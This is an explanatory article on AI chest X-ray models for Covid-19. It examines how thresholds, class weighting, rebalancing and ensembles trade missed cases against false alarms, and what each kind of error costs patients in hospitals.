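# AI Screening of Chest X-Rays for Covid-19: Missed Cases, False Alarms and the Choice of Threshold

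## What does a Covid-19 chest X-ray model do, and how are its errors counted?

A Covid-19 chest X-ray model is a computer program that estimates from a chest X-ray whether a patient has Covid-19. Most of these programs are neural networks, which learn from thousands of X-rays of patients whose infection status is already known from a laboratory test. Researchers began building them in early 2020. Gensheimer (2026), in *Creating strong predictive models in oncology*, counted over 1,000 papers on the subject in PubMed, the main index of medical research.

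A Covid-19 chest X-ray model can make two kinds of error. It can call an infected patient negative, which is a miss (false negative), or call an uninfected patient positive, which is a false alarm (false positive). Many developers believed that a miss does more harm than a false alarm, so a model should err toward calling patients positive. Whether they were right depends on how much harm each error does, how often the models make it, how common the infection is among the people tested, and how the hospital uses the result.

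### Why hospitals looked to X-rays

The standard test for the virus is RT-PCR (reverse transcription polymerase chain reaction), which detects the virus's genetic material in a swab from the nose or throat. For HHS OIG's *Hospital Experiences Responding to the COVID-19 Pandemic*, the inspector general of the US health department surveyed administrators at 323 hospitals by telephone between 23 and 27 March 2020. They described severe shortages of testing supplies and long waits for results. An RT-PCR test takes at least 24 hours, according to Cochrane's 2022 evidence review *How accurate is chest imaging for diagnosing COVID-19?* The 376 tests in *A Characteristic Chest Radiographic Pattern in the Setting of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021) took 2.5 days on average, and hospitals had to decide where to place patients with symptoms before the results arrived.

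Hospitals already had X-ray machines. In *COVID-Net*, Wang, Lin and Wong (2020) presented one of the first openly available models, developed at the University of Waterloo in Canada. They argued that an X-ray is quick and that staff can take it while the swab is at the laboratory. The machines are standard equipment even in hospitals that cannot afford CT scanners, which build a three-dimensional picture from many X-rays. Portable units can go into an isolation room, so the patient does not have to travel through the hospital. Wang and colleagues saw the supply of radiologists to read the images as the bottleneck, and they offered the network as help with the reading.

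Professional bodies were more cautious. The American College of Radiology (ACR, 2020) warned in March that the signs of Covid-19 on a chest image overlap with those of influenza and other infections, and that a viral test had to confirm the diagnosis even when the image looked typical. In its June guide, *Use of chest imaging in COVID-19* (2020), the World Health Organization (WHO) suggested imaging for patients with symptoms when RT-PCR was unavailable, when its results were late, or when a first test was negative but doctors still strongly suspected Covid-19. Even then, WHO advised using the image alongside clinical and laboratory data, and it rated the evidence for this advice as low in certainty.

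### What the infection looks like, and when it does not show

A healthy lung is mostly air and looks dark on an X-ray. Covid-19 pneumonia fills parts of it with fluid and inflamed tissue, which look pale. Radiologists use the term ground-glass opacity for a faint haze that makes the edges of the blood vessels hard to see, and consolidation for a denser, more even whitening that hides the vessels. In Covid-19 the patches tend to lie in both lungs, toward the outer edges and the bottom. Abougazia, Alnuaimi and colleagues (2021), in *Chest X-Ray Findings in COVID-19 Patients Presenting to Primary Care*, found ground-glass opacity in 93% of the X-rays that showed any sign of the disease, and involvement of the lower lung in 87%. Other infections can produce the same signs. Chapman, Willner and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Detecting COVID-19 Pneumonia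 on Chest Imaging*, describe them as nonspecific but useful as supporting evidence when the rest of the clinical picture fits.

Many infected people have no visible lung changes on a chest X-ray. In *Frequency and Distribution of Chest Radiographic Findings in Patients Positive for COVID-19* (2020), two radiologists scored the X-rays of 64 hospital patients, all of whom eventually tested positive by RT-PCR. The first X-ray was abnormal in 44 of them (69%), while the first RT-PCR was positive in 58 (91%). The lung changes peaked 10 to 12 days after symptoms began. *Diagnostic imaging in COVID-19 pneumonia*, a literature review, reports that before then the haze in the lungs may be too faint to show up, or may be hidden behind the diaphragm or the heart.

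The share of infected patients with visible signs on an X-ray therefore depends heavily on who comes in, and when. Abougazia and colleagues studied 2,485 patients of Qatar's public health centres who had tested positive and had an X-ray within 72 hours of the swab. About 59% of the patients were under 40, and only 417 of the X-rays (16.8%) showed signs of Covid-19. *Chest X-ray findings in a large cohort of 1117 patients* covers four centres in Lombardy, where the mean age was 63 and the first X-ray was positive in 80.3% of patients.

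This limits what any reader, human or machine, can achieve. In the Qatari clinics, a reader who caught every visible sign would still have missed 83% of the infected. To find more, the reader would have had to guess which normal-looking X-rays to call positive, and would have flagged infected and uninfected patients at the same rate. A neural network may detect traces that radiologists overlook, so the radiologists' figure is not a strict limit, but no reader can detect the infection from an X-ray taken before the virus has changed the patient's lungs.

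### From image to score to call

The model in *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (Zhang, Tie and colleagues, 2022) is a fairly typical example. The software first shrinks each X-ray to 224 by 224 pixels, each a number for a shade of grey. The network then puts these numbers through many layers of arithmetic to produce a single score, which is higher the more the image resembles those of infected patients. Training compares the score for each X-ray with the RT-PCR result and adjusts the network's internal weights to reduce the gap.

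Zhang and colleagues started with networks already trained on everyday photographs and on 112,120 older chest X-rays labeled for 14 common conditions. They then trained these networks on 17,537 X-rays from 8,066 patients of one hospital group in Detroit. The final model combines five such networks.

To turn a model's score into a yes or a no, somebody has to choose a threshold, the score above which the output counts as a positive call. Zhang and colleagues set theirs at 0.7. The score need not be a probability, so a score of 0.6 does not guarantee that 60% of patients with that score are infected. Some models have more than one output. COVID-Net, for instance, sorts X-rays into no infection, other infection and Covid-19, and someone must still decide how strong the Covid-19 output has to be before staff act on it.

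### Counting the errors

Suppose 1,000 patients come to a hospital with a cough and a fever, and RT-PCR later shows that 200 of them are infected. The prevalence, the share of people tested who have the disease, is then 20%. The patients and the model in the table are invented.

| | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Infected, positive call | 100 | 160 |
| Infected, negative call (misses) | 100 | 40 |
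| Uninfected, positive call (false alarms) | 40 | 240 |
| Uninfected, negative call | 760 | 560 |
| Sensitivity | 100 of 200 = 50% | 160 of 200 = 80% |
| Specificity | 760 of 800 = 95% | 560 of 800 = 70% |
| Positive predictive value | 100 of 140 = 71% | 160 of 400 = 40% |
| Negative predictive value | 760 of 860 = 88% | 560 of 600 = 93% |

Sensitivity, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of infected people whom the test calls positive. Specificity is the share of uninfected people whom it calls negative. A doctor who doesn't yet know whether a patient is infected needs to know how likely a positive call is to be right. This is the positive predictive value (PPV), or precision, the share of positive calls that are right. The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of negative calls that are right. PPV and NPV change with prevalence even when sensitivity and specificity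 stay the same. The alert rate is the share of all X-rays that get a positive call, here 14% at the higher threshold and 40% at the lower.

Every patient who scores above 0.7 also scores above 0.3, so lowering the threshold can only add positive calls, some right and some wrong. Here the hospital finds 60 more infected patients but also raises 200 more false alarms, a little over three for each miss avoided. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the cost ratio, the number of false alarms that people judge to be as bad as one miss. A positive lean is any choice in training or use that accepts more false alarms to reduce misses.

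Accuracy, the share of all calls that are right, does not show this trade-off. It is 86% at the higher threshold and 72% at the lower. A program that called all 1,000 patients negative would be 80% accurate, better than the lower threshold, without finding a single case. Accuracy gives a miss and a false alarm equal weight, a choice few doctors would make on purpose.

Each threshold gives a sensitivity and a specificity, and the pair is called an operating point. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots all of a model's operating points, with sensitivity on the vertical axis and the false alarm rate (100% minus specificity) on the horizontal axis. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen infected patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen uninfected one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. If straight lines join the bottom-left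 corner of the plot, the two invented points and the top-right corner, the area under them is about 0.8.

That is close to a real result. Zhang and colleagues measured AUCs from 0.79 to 0.82 on four sets of test patients. At their threshold of 0.7, sensitivity was 45% to 52% and specificity was 91% to 95%. However, they had first used another program to remove X-rays without abnormal findings, so their count of misses left out infected patients with normal X-rays. Including these patients would very probably have lowered the sensitivity.

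An AUC summarizes a model's performance across all thresholds, but a hospital uses only one. *Benchmarking Classification Tasks of Chest X-ray AI* (2025), which tested ten models on data from six countries, recommends that evaluators choose a threshold in advance to suit the clinical task and judge the model at that threshold. The study looked at chest X-ray AI for other findings, not Covid-19 in particular, but its recommendation applies to Covid-19 models too.

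Human readers also use thresholds, though they seldom write them down as numbers. In *A Characteristic Chest Radiographic Pattern in the Setting of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, readers classified 37 of the 376 X-rays as having the characteristic Covid-19 appearance. Of these 37 patients, 31 were infected, a PPV of 84%. But 200 of the 376 patients had the virus, so the sensitivity was 15.5%, and the specificity was 96.6%. Another 215 X-rays had nonspecific abnormalities. Counting those as positive too would have raised the alert rate from 10% to 67%.

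*Operating Point*, a public web page by NHSX, then the digital unit of Britain's health service, shows the trade-off between missed cases and false alarms for a model trained on X-rays from the National COVID-19 Chest Imaging Database (NCCID). The health service's AI unit began collecting chest images for the NCCID in May 2020, and by February 2022 the database held over 60,000 images from more than 27 hospital trusts, according to NHS England. Most of them are X-rays and CT scans. *An overview of the National COVID-19 Chest Imaging Database* reports that the data match national Covid-19 figures well on some measures, such as sex, but differ on others. NHSX tested the model on 4,872 patients kept out of the training data, of whom 1,415 were positive by RT-PCR. The page shows the ROC curve, the scores of positive and negative patients, and the same counts and percentages as the table above.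 NHSX built the model as a research prototype and ruled out real use.

The page's advice on where to put the threshold is less helpful. NHSX writes that developers would typically choose it to detect as many patients with symptoms as possible while keeping false alarms as low as possible. No threshold does both, so the advice leads to a particular threshold only after someone has decided how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one missed case.

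### Screening and triage

In public health, screening means testing people who have no symptoms, while triage means sorting patients who have come in because they are ill. Papers on Covid-19 models blur the two, and most studies that use the word "screening" did triage. Wang and colleagues, for example, present COVID-Net as a screening tool, but they intend it for deciding which suspected patients should get a PCR test first and which treatment fits the infection.

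The difference matters because people without symptoms are less often infected and, when they are, their infections are less visible on an image. Cochrane analysed the groups separately. In its 94 studies of patients with suspected Covid-19, 53% had it, and X-rays detected 73% of those cases. In its ten studies of people without symptoms, 10% were infected, and only one of the ten used X-rays. There was enough evidence to compare the groups for CT, whose sensitivity fell from 87% in suspected patients to 56% in infected people without symptoms.

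WHO suggested early on that symptom-free contacts of Covid-19 patients should have no chest imaging, and that imaging should not be used for diagnosis in patients with symptoms if RT-PCR results came in time. It thought imaging was likely to help some patients, including those who needed a hospital bed whatever the diagnosis, when staff had to choose between a Covid-19 ward and another ward for them. The strongest case for using an X-ray model was for this kind of triage.

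### Use in hospitals, then and now

In advisory use, a clinician sees the model's output and makes the decision. In autonomous use, the output takes effect without a clinician reading the X-ray.

The Royal Bolton Hospital in England adopted a commercial product, qXR, in 2020 (Health Innovation Manchester, *Royal Bolton Hospital joins forces with Qure.ai to use AI*). The software gives each X-ray a Covid-19 score, and the head of the company that makes it expected doctors to use the score as advice when sorting patients into high, medium and low priority. In the United States, Sun, Peng and colleagues (2021) followed a diagnostic support tool across 12 hospitals in *A Prospective Observational Study*. Gensheimer wrote in February 2026 that, as far as he knew, none of the models had reached clinical deployment. These two cases suggest that he slightly overstated this, but they are few compared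 with a thousand papers.

His explanation is that swab tests are accurate and fast, so hospitals no longer have much reason to diagnose Covid-19 from an X-ray. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged this in 2022, when RT-PCR and rapid antigen tests had become widely available. They also thought models about as accurate as theirs were not good enough to diagnose Covid-19 on their own, and were better suited to deciding which X-rays a radiologist should read first.

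## Why and how did developers make models lean toward positive calls?

The argument for leaning toward positive calls is that an infected patient whom the model calls negative may get treatment late and may pass the virus on. Li, Han and colleagues gave both reasons in *Robust Screening of COVID-19 from Chest X-ray via Discriminative Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2020), and they criticized earlier Covid-19 models for treating all errors as equally serious.

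Li and colleagues' model sorts X-rays into healthy, Covid-19 and other pneumonia. They ranked its possible errors using the experience of clinical experts. The worst was calling a Covid-19 patient healthy, followed by mistaking Covid-19 for another pneumonia. Errors about patients with other pneumonias came next, and errors about healthy people came last. They also ranked calling another pneumonia Covid-19 as worse than calling it healthy, which is hard to defend because a patient with bacterial pneumonia who is called healthy may go home without the antibiotics they need.

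### How far the developers meant to go

Wang and colleagues wanted COVID-Net to miss few cases, but they also set a limit on false alarms. They used a program to search for a network design with a sensitivity of at least 80% and a PPV of at least 80%. They included the PPV requirement because each false alarm leads to an extra PCR test and extra care at the hospital. A PPV of 80% allows one false alarm for every four infected patients found.

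COVID-Net reached a sensitivity of 91.0% and a PPV of 98.9%. These percentages fit a test set with 100 Covid-19 images, of which the network found 91 and missed nine, with one false alarm in a patient who had another infection. Although Wang and colleagues argued for sensitivity, their network leaned toward negative calls. Even if it had found all 100, it could have raised 25 false alarms and still met the PPV target.

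A year later, the same group raised both requirements to 95% in *COVID-Net CXR-2* (Pavlova, Terhljan and colleagues, 2021). They tested the new network on 200 infected and 200 uninfected images. It missed nine infections and raised six false alarms, for a sensitivity of 95.5% and a PPV of 97.0%. The original COVID-Net scored 93.5% and 100% on the same test, with 13 misses and no false alarms. (The paper reports an accuracy of 94.0% for the older network, but these figures give 96.8%.) Pavlova and colleagues called the trade-off reasonable because new, more infectious variants were spreading. On this test, where half of the images came from infected patients, the new network added 1.5 false alarms for each miss it avoided. Among 1,000 patients of whom 100 are infected, the same change would avoid two misses and add 27 false alarms.

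Karim, Decker and colleagues (2020), in *DeepCOVIDExplainer*, also wrote that they mainly wanted to limit missed cases. They considered their 90.5% sensitivity for Covid-19 acceptable beside COVID-Net's 91%. (The 96.12% that they call PPV is actually the share of infected patients found.) They reasoned that a pneumonia diagnosis carries much less risk than a Covid-19 diagnosis, so a hospital using several models should act on the highest score any of them gives.

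The developers wanted the models to work alongside a doctor. They imagined the software helping a less specialized doctor sort patients in a hospital that had run out of tests or whose radiologists were busy. They wrote that a fully automated method that no human could verify would be "unconscionable and potentially dangerous". Having a doctor check the positive calls also makes the lean toward them easier to accept, because the doctor can overturn some of the false alarms.

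In 2025, after the emergency had ended, Marsico, Quintero-Rincón and Batatia still wrote in *Epanechnikov nonparametric kernel density estimation based feature-learning* that sensitivity should be as high as possible, even if that meant more false alarms. Their simple model reduces each X-ray to two numbers that describe the spread of its pixel brightness, and they did not mean it to compete with neural networks. In testing, it missed 457 of 1,122 Covid-19 images, a sensitivity of 59%, and raised false alarms on 780 of 3,021 healthy images.

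Marsico and colleagues took one large constant in the model's formula as a sign that the model leans toward detection. But that constant is only one of three terms in the score, and the model's 457 missed cases are not evidence of that. They also drew a dividing line at a score of 0.25, where the scores of the Covid-19 images are most concentrated. This leaves many infected patients on the negative side, which is an odd choice for anyone who puts sensitivity first.

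### Lowering the threshold

The simplest way to make a model lean toward positive calls is to train it as usual and then lower the threshold. This requires no retraining, and the hospital can undo it at any time. It only moves the operating point along the same ROC curve.

The number of extra false alarms that come with leaning toward positive calls depends on how well the model separates infected from healthy people. Marsico and colleagues' model has an AUC of about 0.7. If the scores of the two groups followed bell curves of equal width with that AUC, a threshold low enough to find 90% of the infected would leave a specificity of about 29%, so more than two-thirds of the healthy people would get a positive call. On their test images, lowering the threshold this far would find about 345 more infected patients and raise about 1,350 more false alarms, nearly four for each miss avoided.

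### Penalizing misses during training

Developers can also make a model lean toward positive calls during training. A network learns by reducing a penalty that grows as its score moves away from the right answer. With the usual penalty, an infected patient with score *s* adds −log *s*, and an uninfected patient adds −log(1 − *s*). Class weighting multiplies the penalty for infected patients by a weight *w*, so a low score for an infected patient adds *w* times as much.

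The effect on the scores follows from a short calculation. Take a group of patients whose X-rays look alike, and let *q* be the share of them who are infected. The average penalty for giving them all the score *s* is

−*w* *q* log *s* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *s*),

and it is smallest when

*s* = *w* *q* / (*w* *q* + 1 − *q*).

Without weighting, *w* is 1 and the best score is *q*, the true probability of infection. A larger weight raises the best score above *q*, as the table shows.

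| True probability of infection | Best score, weight 1 | Best score, weight 9 | Best score, weight 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

A developer who trains with a weight of 9 and keeps the threshold at 0.5 therefore calls positive everyone with at least a 10% chance of infection. Training without weights and setting the threshold at 0.1 gives the same calls, as long as the network learns equally well both ways.

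Karim and colleagues used class weights, mainly because they had few Covid-19 images. Li and colleagues worried that large weights in the penalty can make training unstable, so they instead multiplied the network's raw outputs by a table of costs before converting them to probabilities. They reported that the network then found every Covid-19 case, but their whole collection held only 239 Covid-19 images, too few to show that a model never misses a case. The network's overall accuracy was 97.0% with the cost table and 97.2% without it. The table apparently shifted errors from one group of patients to another and did little to reduce their number.

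### Rebalancing the training images

Covid-19 images were scarce in 2020. Wang and colleagues had 358 among 13,975 X-rays, or 2.6%. They trained their network on batches of 64 images, so an ordinary batch would have held only one or two Covid-19 images. Both COVID-Net papers describe rebalancing the batches to give the network a more even mix of infected and uninfected patients.

Rebalancing affects the scores the same way as a class weight. In Pavlova and colleagues' data, 5,210 of 19,203 images (27%) came from infected patients. If they filled half of each batch with these images, they raised the odds of infection in the training data by a factor of 2.7, and the formula above applies with *w* = 2.7. A patient whose true probability of infection was 27% would then get a score of 0.5.

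Developers can set a class weight to reflect how much worse they judge a miss to be than a false alarm. Rebalancing usually reflects no such judgment, and the size of the lean it produces depends on how many Covid-19 images the developers happened to have. COVID-Net's collection was far more lopsided than its successor's, so rebalancing to an even mix would have produced a much stronger lean in the first network than in the second, even if a miss was equally harmful for both.

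### Taking the highest score of several models

Karim and colleagues recommended combining several models and using the highest score any of them gives. If each model has the same threshold, one positive call is enough to make the combined result positive.

Suppose that three models each have a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%, that their errors are independent, and that one positive call is enough to label a patient positive. The combination misses an infected patient only if all three models do, which has a probability of 0.15 × 0.15 × 0.15, or 0.3%, so the combined sensitivity is 99.7%. An uninfected patient gets a negative call only if all three models agree on it, which has a probability of 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, so the specificity falls to 86%. Among 200 infected and 800 uninfected patients, misses fall from 30 to about one, while false alarms rise from 40 to 114.

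This is a much better trade-off than lowering one model's threshold. If the model's scores for infected and uninfected patients follow bell curves of equal width, lowering its threshold until it finds 99.7% of the infected would cut its specificity to about 49%. Three independent models do better because each adds information that the others lack.

Real models share many of their errors because developers usually train them on the same images with the same labels, so they tend to learn the same features. Every model is also likely to miss the infected patients whose X-rays look normal. Suppose that all three models miss the same 10 of every 100 infected patients for this reason and err independently on the other 90. Each model still has a sensitivity of 85%, but their combined sensitivity is now only 90%. The false alarms overlap as well, for example in patients with another pneumonia that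 looks like Covid-19. If all three models call the same 3% of uninfected patients positive and err independently on the rest, the combined specificity is 91%. The rule then gives a modest shift toward positive calls and loses most of its advantage over a lower threshold.

Karim and colleagues trained six network designs on the same collection of X-rays, saved 20 versions of each from a single training run, and kept the best. Their comparison of the ensemble to a panel of independent radiologists overstates the models' independence, because radiologists on a panel have trained on different patients.

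In their own experiment, averaging the models' probabilities did better than the maximum rule they recommended. It gave their best ensemble a precision of 94.6% and a recall of 94.3%, against 93.7% and 92.6% for the maximum rule. They explained that averaging dampens the effect of a single model with an unusually high score, which can sway the maximum. The precision and recall figures are averages over healthy, pneumonia and Covid-19 images, so they do not show which rule found more Covid-19 cases. If the maximum rule picks the highest score for any of the three classes, it also need not favor Covid-19, because one model that gives a very high probability of "healthy" can outweigh the others. A developer who wants both fewer errors and a positive lean can average the models' probabilities and then lower the threshold on the average.

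### Does the lean improve the model?

An ensemble can raise the ROC curve because it draws on more than one model. Class weights and rebalancing change what the network learns, so in principle they could raise the curve too. Most of the evidence suggests they only move the model to a different point on the same curve, and they sometimes lower the curve. Little of this evidence comes from Covid-19 X-rays.

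van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, used data on 3,369 women with a tumor near the ovary, 20% of whom had cancer. They trained simple statistical models on the data as they were, and again after evening out the two groups in three ways: discarding women without cancer, duplicating women with it, or creating artificial cases. The AUC was 0.79 to 0.80 throughout. With the threshold at 0.5, the uncorrected models found about 30% of the cancers at a specificity of 96%. Rebalancing raised the sensitivity to around 70% and lowered the specificity to around 76%. Lowering the threshold of the uncorrected models to 0.19, the share of cancers in the training data, had nearly the same effect.

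Other methods show the same pattern. In *A weighted-likelihood framework for class imbalance in Bayesian prediction models* (2025), weighting left the AUC at 0.83 but raised sensitivity from 15% to 69% and lowered specificity from 99% to 68%. In *Tipping the Balance* (2026), Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues retrained a range of models, including a neural network, on ten non-image medical datasets with 605,842 patients in all. None of the three ways of rebalancing raised the AUC overall, and the average changes ran from −0.002 to −0.01. Discarding patients from the larger group did raise the AUC from 0.88 to 0.91 in one dataset, on low blood sugar in intensive care. Andersen and colleagues advise developers to train on the original data and get the sensitivity they want by moving the threshold.

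The closest test to the Covid-19 case used chest X-rays but covered other findings. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to recognize pneumonia, which was present in only 0.3% of their training images. They trained one version with pneumonia weighted 99 to 1 against every other class, and another without weights, whose scores they converted afterwards with the formula above. They ran each version five times and judged both by the weighted penalty, which weighted training is supposed to minimize. The unweighted version still did better, with an average penalty of 0.749 against 0.805. It also did better for an enlarged heart and a collapsed lung, while the two versions were almost equal for infiltration, a hazy patch in the lung. The final yes-or-no calls improved less, and for two of the four findings they did not improve at all.

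The table of best scores helps to explain this result. With a weight of 99, a patient with a 10% chance of disease should get a score of 0.92 and a patient with a 50% chance a score of 0.99. Giving both patients the same high score increases the training penalty only slightly, so the network learns little about the difference between them. Extreme weights can therefore make a network worse at ranking patients, although Autor and colleagues note that weighting might help where the early stages of learning are very easy.

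In *Deep learning model calibration for improving performance in class-imbalanced medical image classification* (2022), Rajaraman, Ganesan and Antani found that the threshold matters in a similar way when developers correct the scores after training. They trained networks on chest X-rays for tuberculosis and on photographs of the retina, with as few as 20 diseased images for every 100 normal ones. Adjusting the scores to match the true frequency of disease clearly improved the calls at the default threshold of 0.5, but made no significant difference once they had picked the best threshold for each network.

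### What happens to the score as a probability

Doctors are likely to read a score of 0.7 as a 70% chance of infection. That reading is right if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 70% of patients with that score are infected. Developers who use weighting or rebalancing deliberately give up calibration. With a weight of 9, a score of 0.7 corresponds to a true probability of about 21%.

The distortion in the ovarian study was close to what the formula gives. The training data held 518 women with cancer and 2,177 without, so balancing the groups multiplied the odds of cancer by 4.2, and the odds in the resulting predictions were too high by a factor of 3.7 to 4.5. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues warned that such scores would send too many women to specialized surgery. If doctors had referred every woman with a score of 0.3 or more, using the rebalanced models would have done more harm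 than referring nobody, by a standard measure that weighs unnecessary referrals against cancers found.

Weighting can also make scores more accurate for one group of patients and less accurate for the other. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) reports that, in models combining several kinds of clinical data, heavier weights made scores more accurate for patients with a condition but moved much of the error to patients without it.

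Developers can often correct the scores afterwards. If they know the weight, they can reverse the formula. Otherwise they can fit a correction on a group of patients in which the disease is as common as in the hospital. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026), a test of tree-based models on five public datasets, one such correction cut the calibration error by up to 66% and lowered the AUC by only 0.002. But according to the review *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), Carriero and colleagues found in simulations in 2025 that recalibration could not always undo the damage from rebalancing. A successful correction also removes the lean toward positive calls, because a threshold of 0.5 again means a 50% chance of infection, so a developer who wants that lean still has to lower the threshold.

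A distorted score does little harm if staff see only a yes or a no and someone set the threshold by checking sensitivity and specificity on real patients. The distortion matters when a doctor reads the score itself, or when a hospital derives the threshold from the number of false alarms it would accept to avoid one miss. A hospital that would accept nine should call positive everyone with at least a 10% chance of infection. But if the developers already gave positive cases a weight of 9 in training, setting the threshold at 0.1 applies the 9-to-1 ratio twice. The model will then call positive everyone with a chance above about 1.2%, as if the hospital had accepted 81 false alarms to avoid each miss.

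## What happens to patients after a miss, and after a false alarm?

The developers who chose to err toward positive results were guessing how much harm a miss and a false alarm each do. That harm depends less on the model than on what the hospital does with the result, and a hospital could use the same model in three ways.

| Use of the model | After a miss | After a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Pathway A: every patient gets RT-PCR, and the model decides only where they wait for the result | An infected patient waits among uninfected ones | An uninfected patient waits in isolation, or among infected patients |
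| Pathway B: only the patients whom the model flags get RT-PCR | The patient gets no test, and staff may never find the infection | The patient has an unnecessary swab, usually with a negative result |
| Pathway C: the model's call is final | The patient gets neither isolation nor treatment for Covid-19 | The patient gets treatment for Covid-19, and doctors may stop looking for the real illness |

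Wang and colleagues had uses of all these kinds in mind for COVID-Net, including standing in for the swab where supplies had run out.

In 2020 a hospital trust in South London adopted something close to pathway A, with doctors rather than a model reading the images (Wake, Morgan and colleagues, 2020, *Reducing nosocomial transmission of COVID-19*). Signs of viral pneumonia on an image were enough to send a patient to a Covid ward. Doubtful cases waited on an assessment ward, in single rooms where possible, for a rapid test that took 30 to 90 minutes. Other patients had a standard swab, and in March and April swab results at the trust had taken a median of two days and up to 11. After a false alarm, a patient who tested negative stayed on the Covid ward, in a side room or a bay for negative patients if there was space, and had a second test. Anyone who then moved to an ordinary ward or went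 home had to quarantine for 14 days.

A real study also used a pathway like B. *Role of Imaging in the Management of Patients with SARS-CoV-2 Lung Involvement* (Maino, Franco et al., 2023) describes a study in which patients with abnormal X-rays went on to a viral test. Among 52 patients with normal X-rays whom doctors suspected of having Covid-19 pneumonia, ten tested positive. Maino and colleagues call that result encouraging, but a hospital that tested only patients with abnormal X-rays would have missed all ten.

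In the invented hospital from the first section, the model at the lower threshold flags 160 of the 200 infected patients (80%) and 240 of the 800 uninfected ones. If RT-PCR detects 90% of infections in the patients swabbed, pathway B confirms 144 of the 160, so the two steps together find 72% of the cases (0.8 × 0.9). Of the 56 infected patients missed, 40 are never swabbed. Swabbing all 1,000 patients would find 180 cases, so pathway B uses 600 fewer swabs but misses 36 more cases.

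Even a perfect swab would find only the 160 infected patients whom the model flagged. Maino and colleagues cite a sensitivity of about 86% for swabs from the nose and throat, which lowers the combined sensitivity of the model and swab to 69%. It may be lower, because patients with visible lung damage tend to be later in their illness, when the nose holds less virus. The swab does rule out almost all of the 240 false alarms, wrongly confirming two or three at the 98.9% specificity that Maino and colleagues cite.

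### Infected patients whom nobody suspects

Few hospitals used an X-ray model, so the measured harms come from errors in viral testing and in doctors' assessments at admission. An infected patient on an open ward is equally dangerous to nearby patients whether a model, a test or a doctor missed the infection.

The closest thing to a comparison of flagged and missed patients comes from University Hospital Basel in 2020. In *Secondary attack rate following on-site isolation of patients with suspected COVID-19*, Ragozzino, Kuehl and colleagues (2024) followed 32 infected patients whom staff had not suspected at first and who shared rooms with 65 others. Excluding two roommates whose virus had a different genetic sequence, ten of 63 (15.9%) caught the infection, about one for every three missed patients. Sequencing confirmed four of these ten transmissions, and the other six had no sequencing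 results. Staff had suspected another 21 infected patients on arrival and isolated them within the shared room until the result came back. None of their 27 exposed roommates had a confirmed infection from them.

The gap probably overstates the effect of suspecting Covid-19. The suspected patients carried less virus, and their roommates spent about 12 hours with them, compared with 20 hours for the other patients' roommates. Staff also tested only nine of the suspected patients' 27 roommates, compared with 41 of the other 65. If the untested roommates are excluded, the difference between the groups is no longer statistically significant.

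Other hospitals found similar or higher risks for roommates:

| Hospital and period | Exposed patients | Share infected |
|---|---|---|
| Basel, 2020, source not suspected | 63 | 15.9% |
| Cleveland, 2020 | 172 | 16% |
| Five hospitals in Ontario, 2022 | 468 | 26.3% |
| Belgrade, 2023 | 416 | 18.8% |

The Cleveland figures come from *Rapid identification and isolation of patients with COVID-19* (Alban, Burke and colleagues, 2022), the Ontario figures from *Risk mitigation of shared room ventilation and filtration on SARS-CoV-2 transmission* (Williams, Schwartz and colleagues, 2025), and the Belgrade figures from *Risk of Infections Among Contacts of COVID-19 Cases in the Healthcare Setting* (Tošković, Marković-Denić and colleagues, 2025). In Cleveland, the risk of infection was 10% when the source had brought the virus into the hospital and 25% when the source had caught it there. In Belgrade,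 it was 7.8% when the source came from the community and over 30% when the source was a patient who had probably or definitely caught it on the wards. The patients missed by a model that reads admission X-rays would be people who arrived infected, so the lower figures may fit better. But staff probably recognized many of the patients behind those figures early, and a negative result from a model would make early recognition less likely.

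The infections spread beyond the roommates. *The burden and dynamics of hospital-acquired SARS-CoV-2 in England* (Cooper, Evans and colleagues, 2023) estimates that between 95,000 and 167,000 inpatients caught the virus in English hospitals from June 2020 to early 2021, or 1% to 2% of admissions. The main sources were patients who had caught it in hospital. Each newly identified patient of this kind was associated with about one further hospital infection the following week, and hospitals with more single rooms had less spread. Most of the hospital infections were never recorded, because patients often went home before they tested positive. Testing only people with symptoms would have found about a quarter of the infections. Some discharged patients then passed the virus on. *The contribution of hospital-acquired infections to the COVID-19 epidemic in England* estimates that up to 15% of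 the hospital cases classed as community infections in the first wave may have been linked to spread in hospitals.

Many of the people who caught the virus in hospital died. At the London trust, Wake and colleagues identified 45 such patients among 662 with Covid-19. Their median age was 81, and they had come in with falls, strokes and other unrelated problems. Forty of them had recently shared a ward with a confirmed case, and 14 died. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Inpatient Mortality* (Ponsford, Ward and colleagues, 2021) pooled 21 studies from the first wave. Of 1,513 patients who had probably or definitely caught the virus in hospital, 37.8% died, compared with 28.9% of the 6,738 who had caught it outside. Among patients with cancer or a transplant, 50.7% of those infected in hospital died, compared with 23.8% of those infected outside.

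Those death rates don't measure the harm of a miss, because they count deaths from any cause among people who were already ill, and the hospital-acquired group was about seven years older on average. Ponsford and colleagues rated the certainty of their general finding as low or very low. Neither study made the comparison that would settle the matter, between infected patients and similar inpatients who stayed uninfected. Still, an infection in 2020 probably did considerable harm to an 81-year-old with a broken hip.

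The missed patients may also suffer from the delay. Wake and colleagues found 44 people who had probably arrived infected but whose first positive test came after more than a week in hospital. Of these, 28 had signs of a respiratory illness or pneumonia on admission, but nobody swabbed them during that week. The other 16 had an early swab that came back negative, which gave false reassurance. In March 2020 hospitals had little specific treatment for a late diagnosis to delay. That changed in June, when a large British trial showed that the steroid dexamethasone lowered the death rate among Covid-19 patients who needed oxygen.

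Harm to staff is harder to trace to particular misses. Wake and colleagues cite a London hospital where over 45% of staff had antibodies to the virus by the end of the first wave, but staff could also have caught it from colleagues, at home, or from patients known to be infected.

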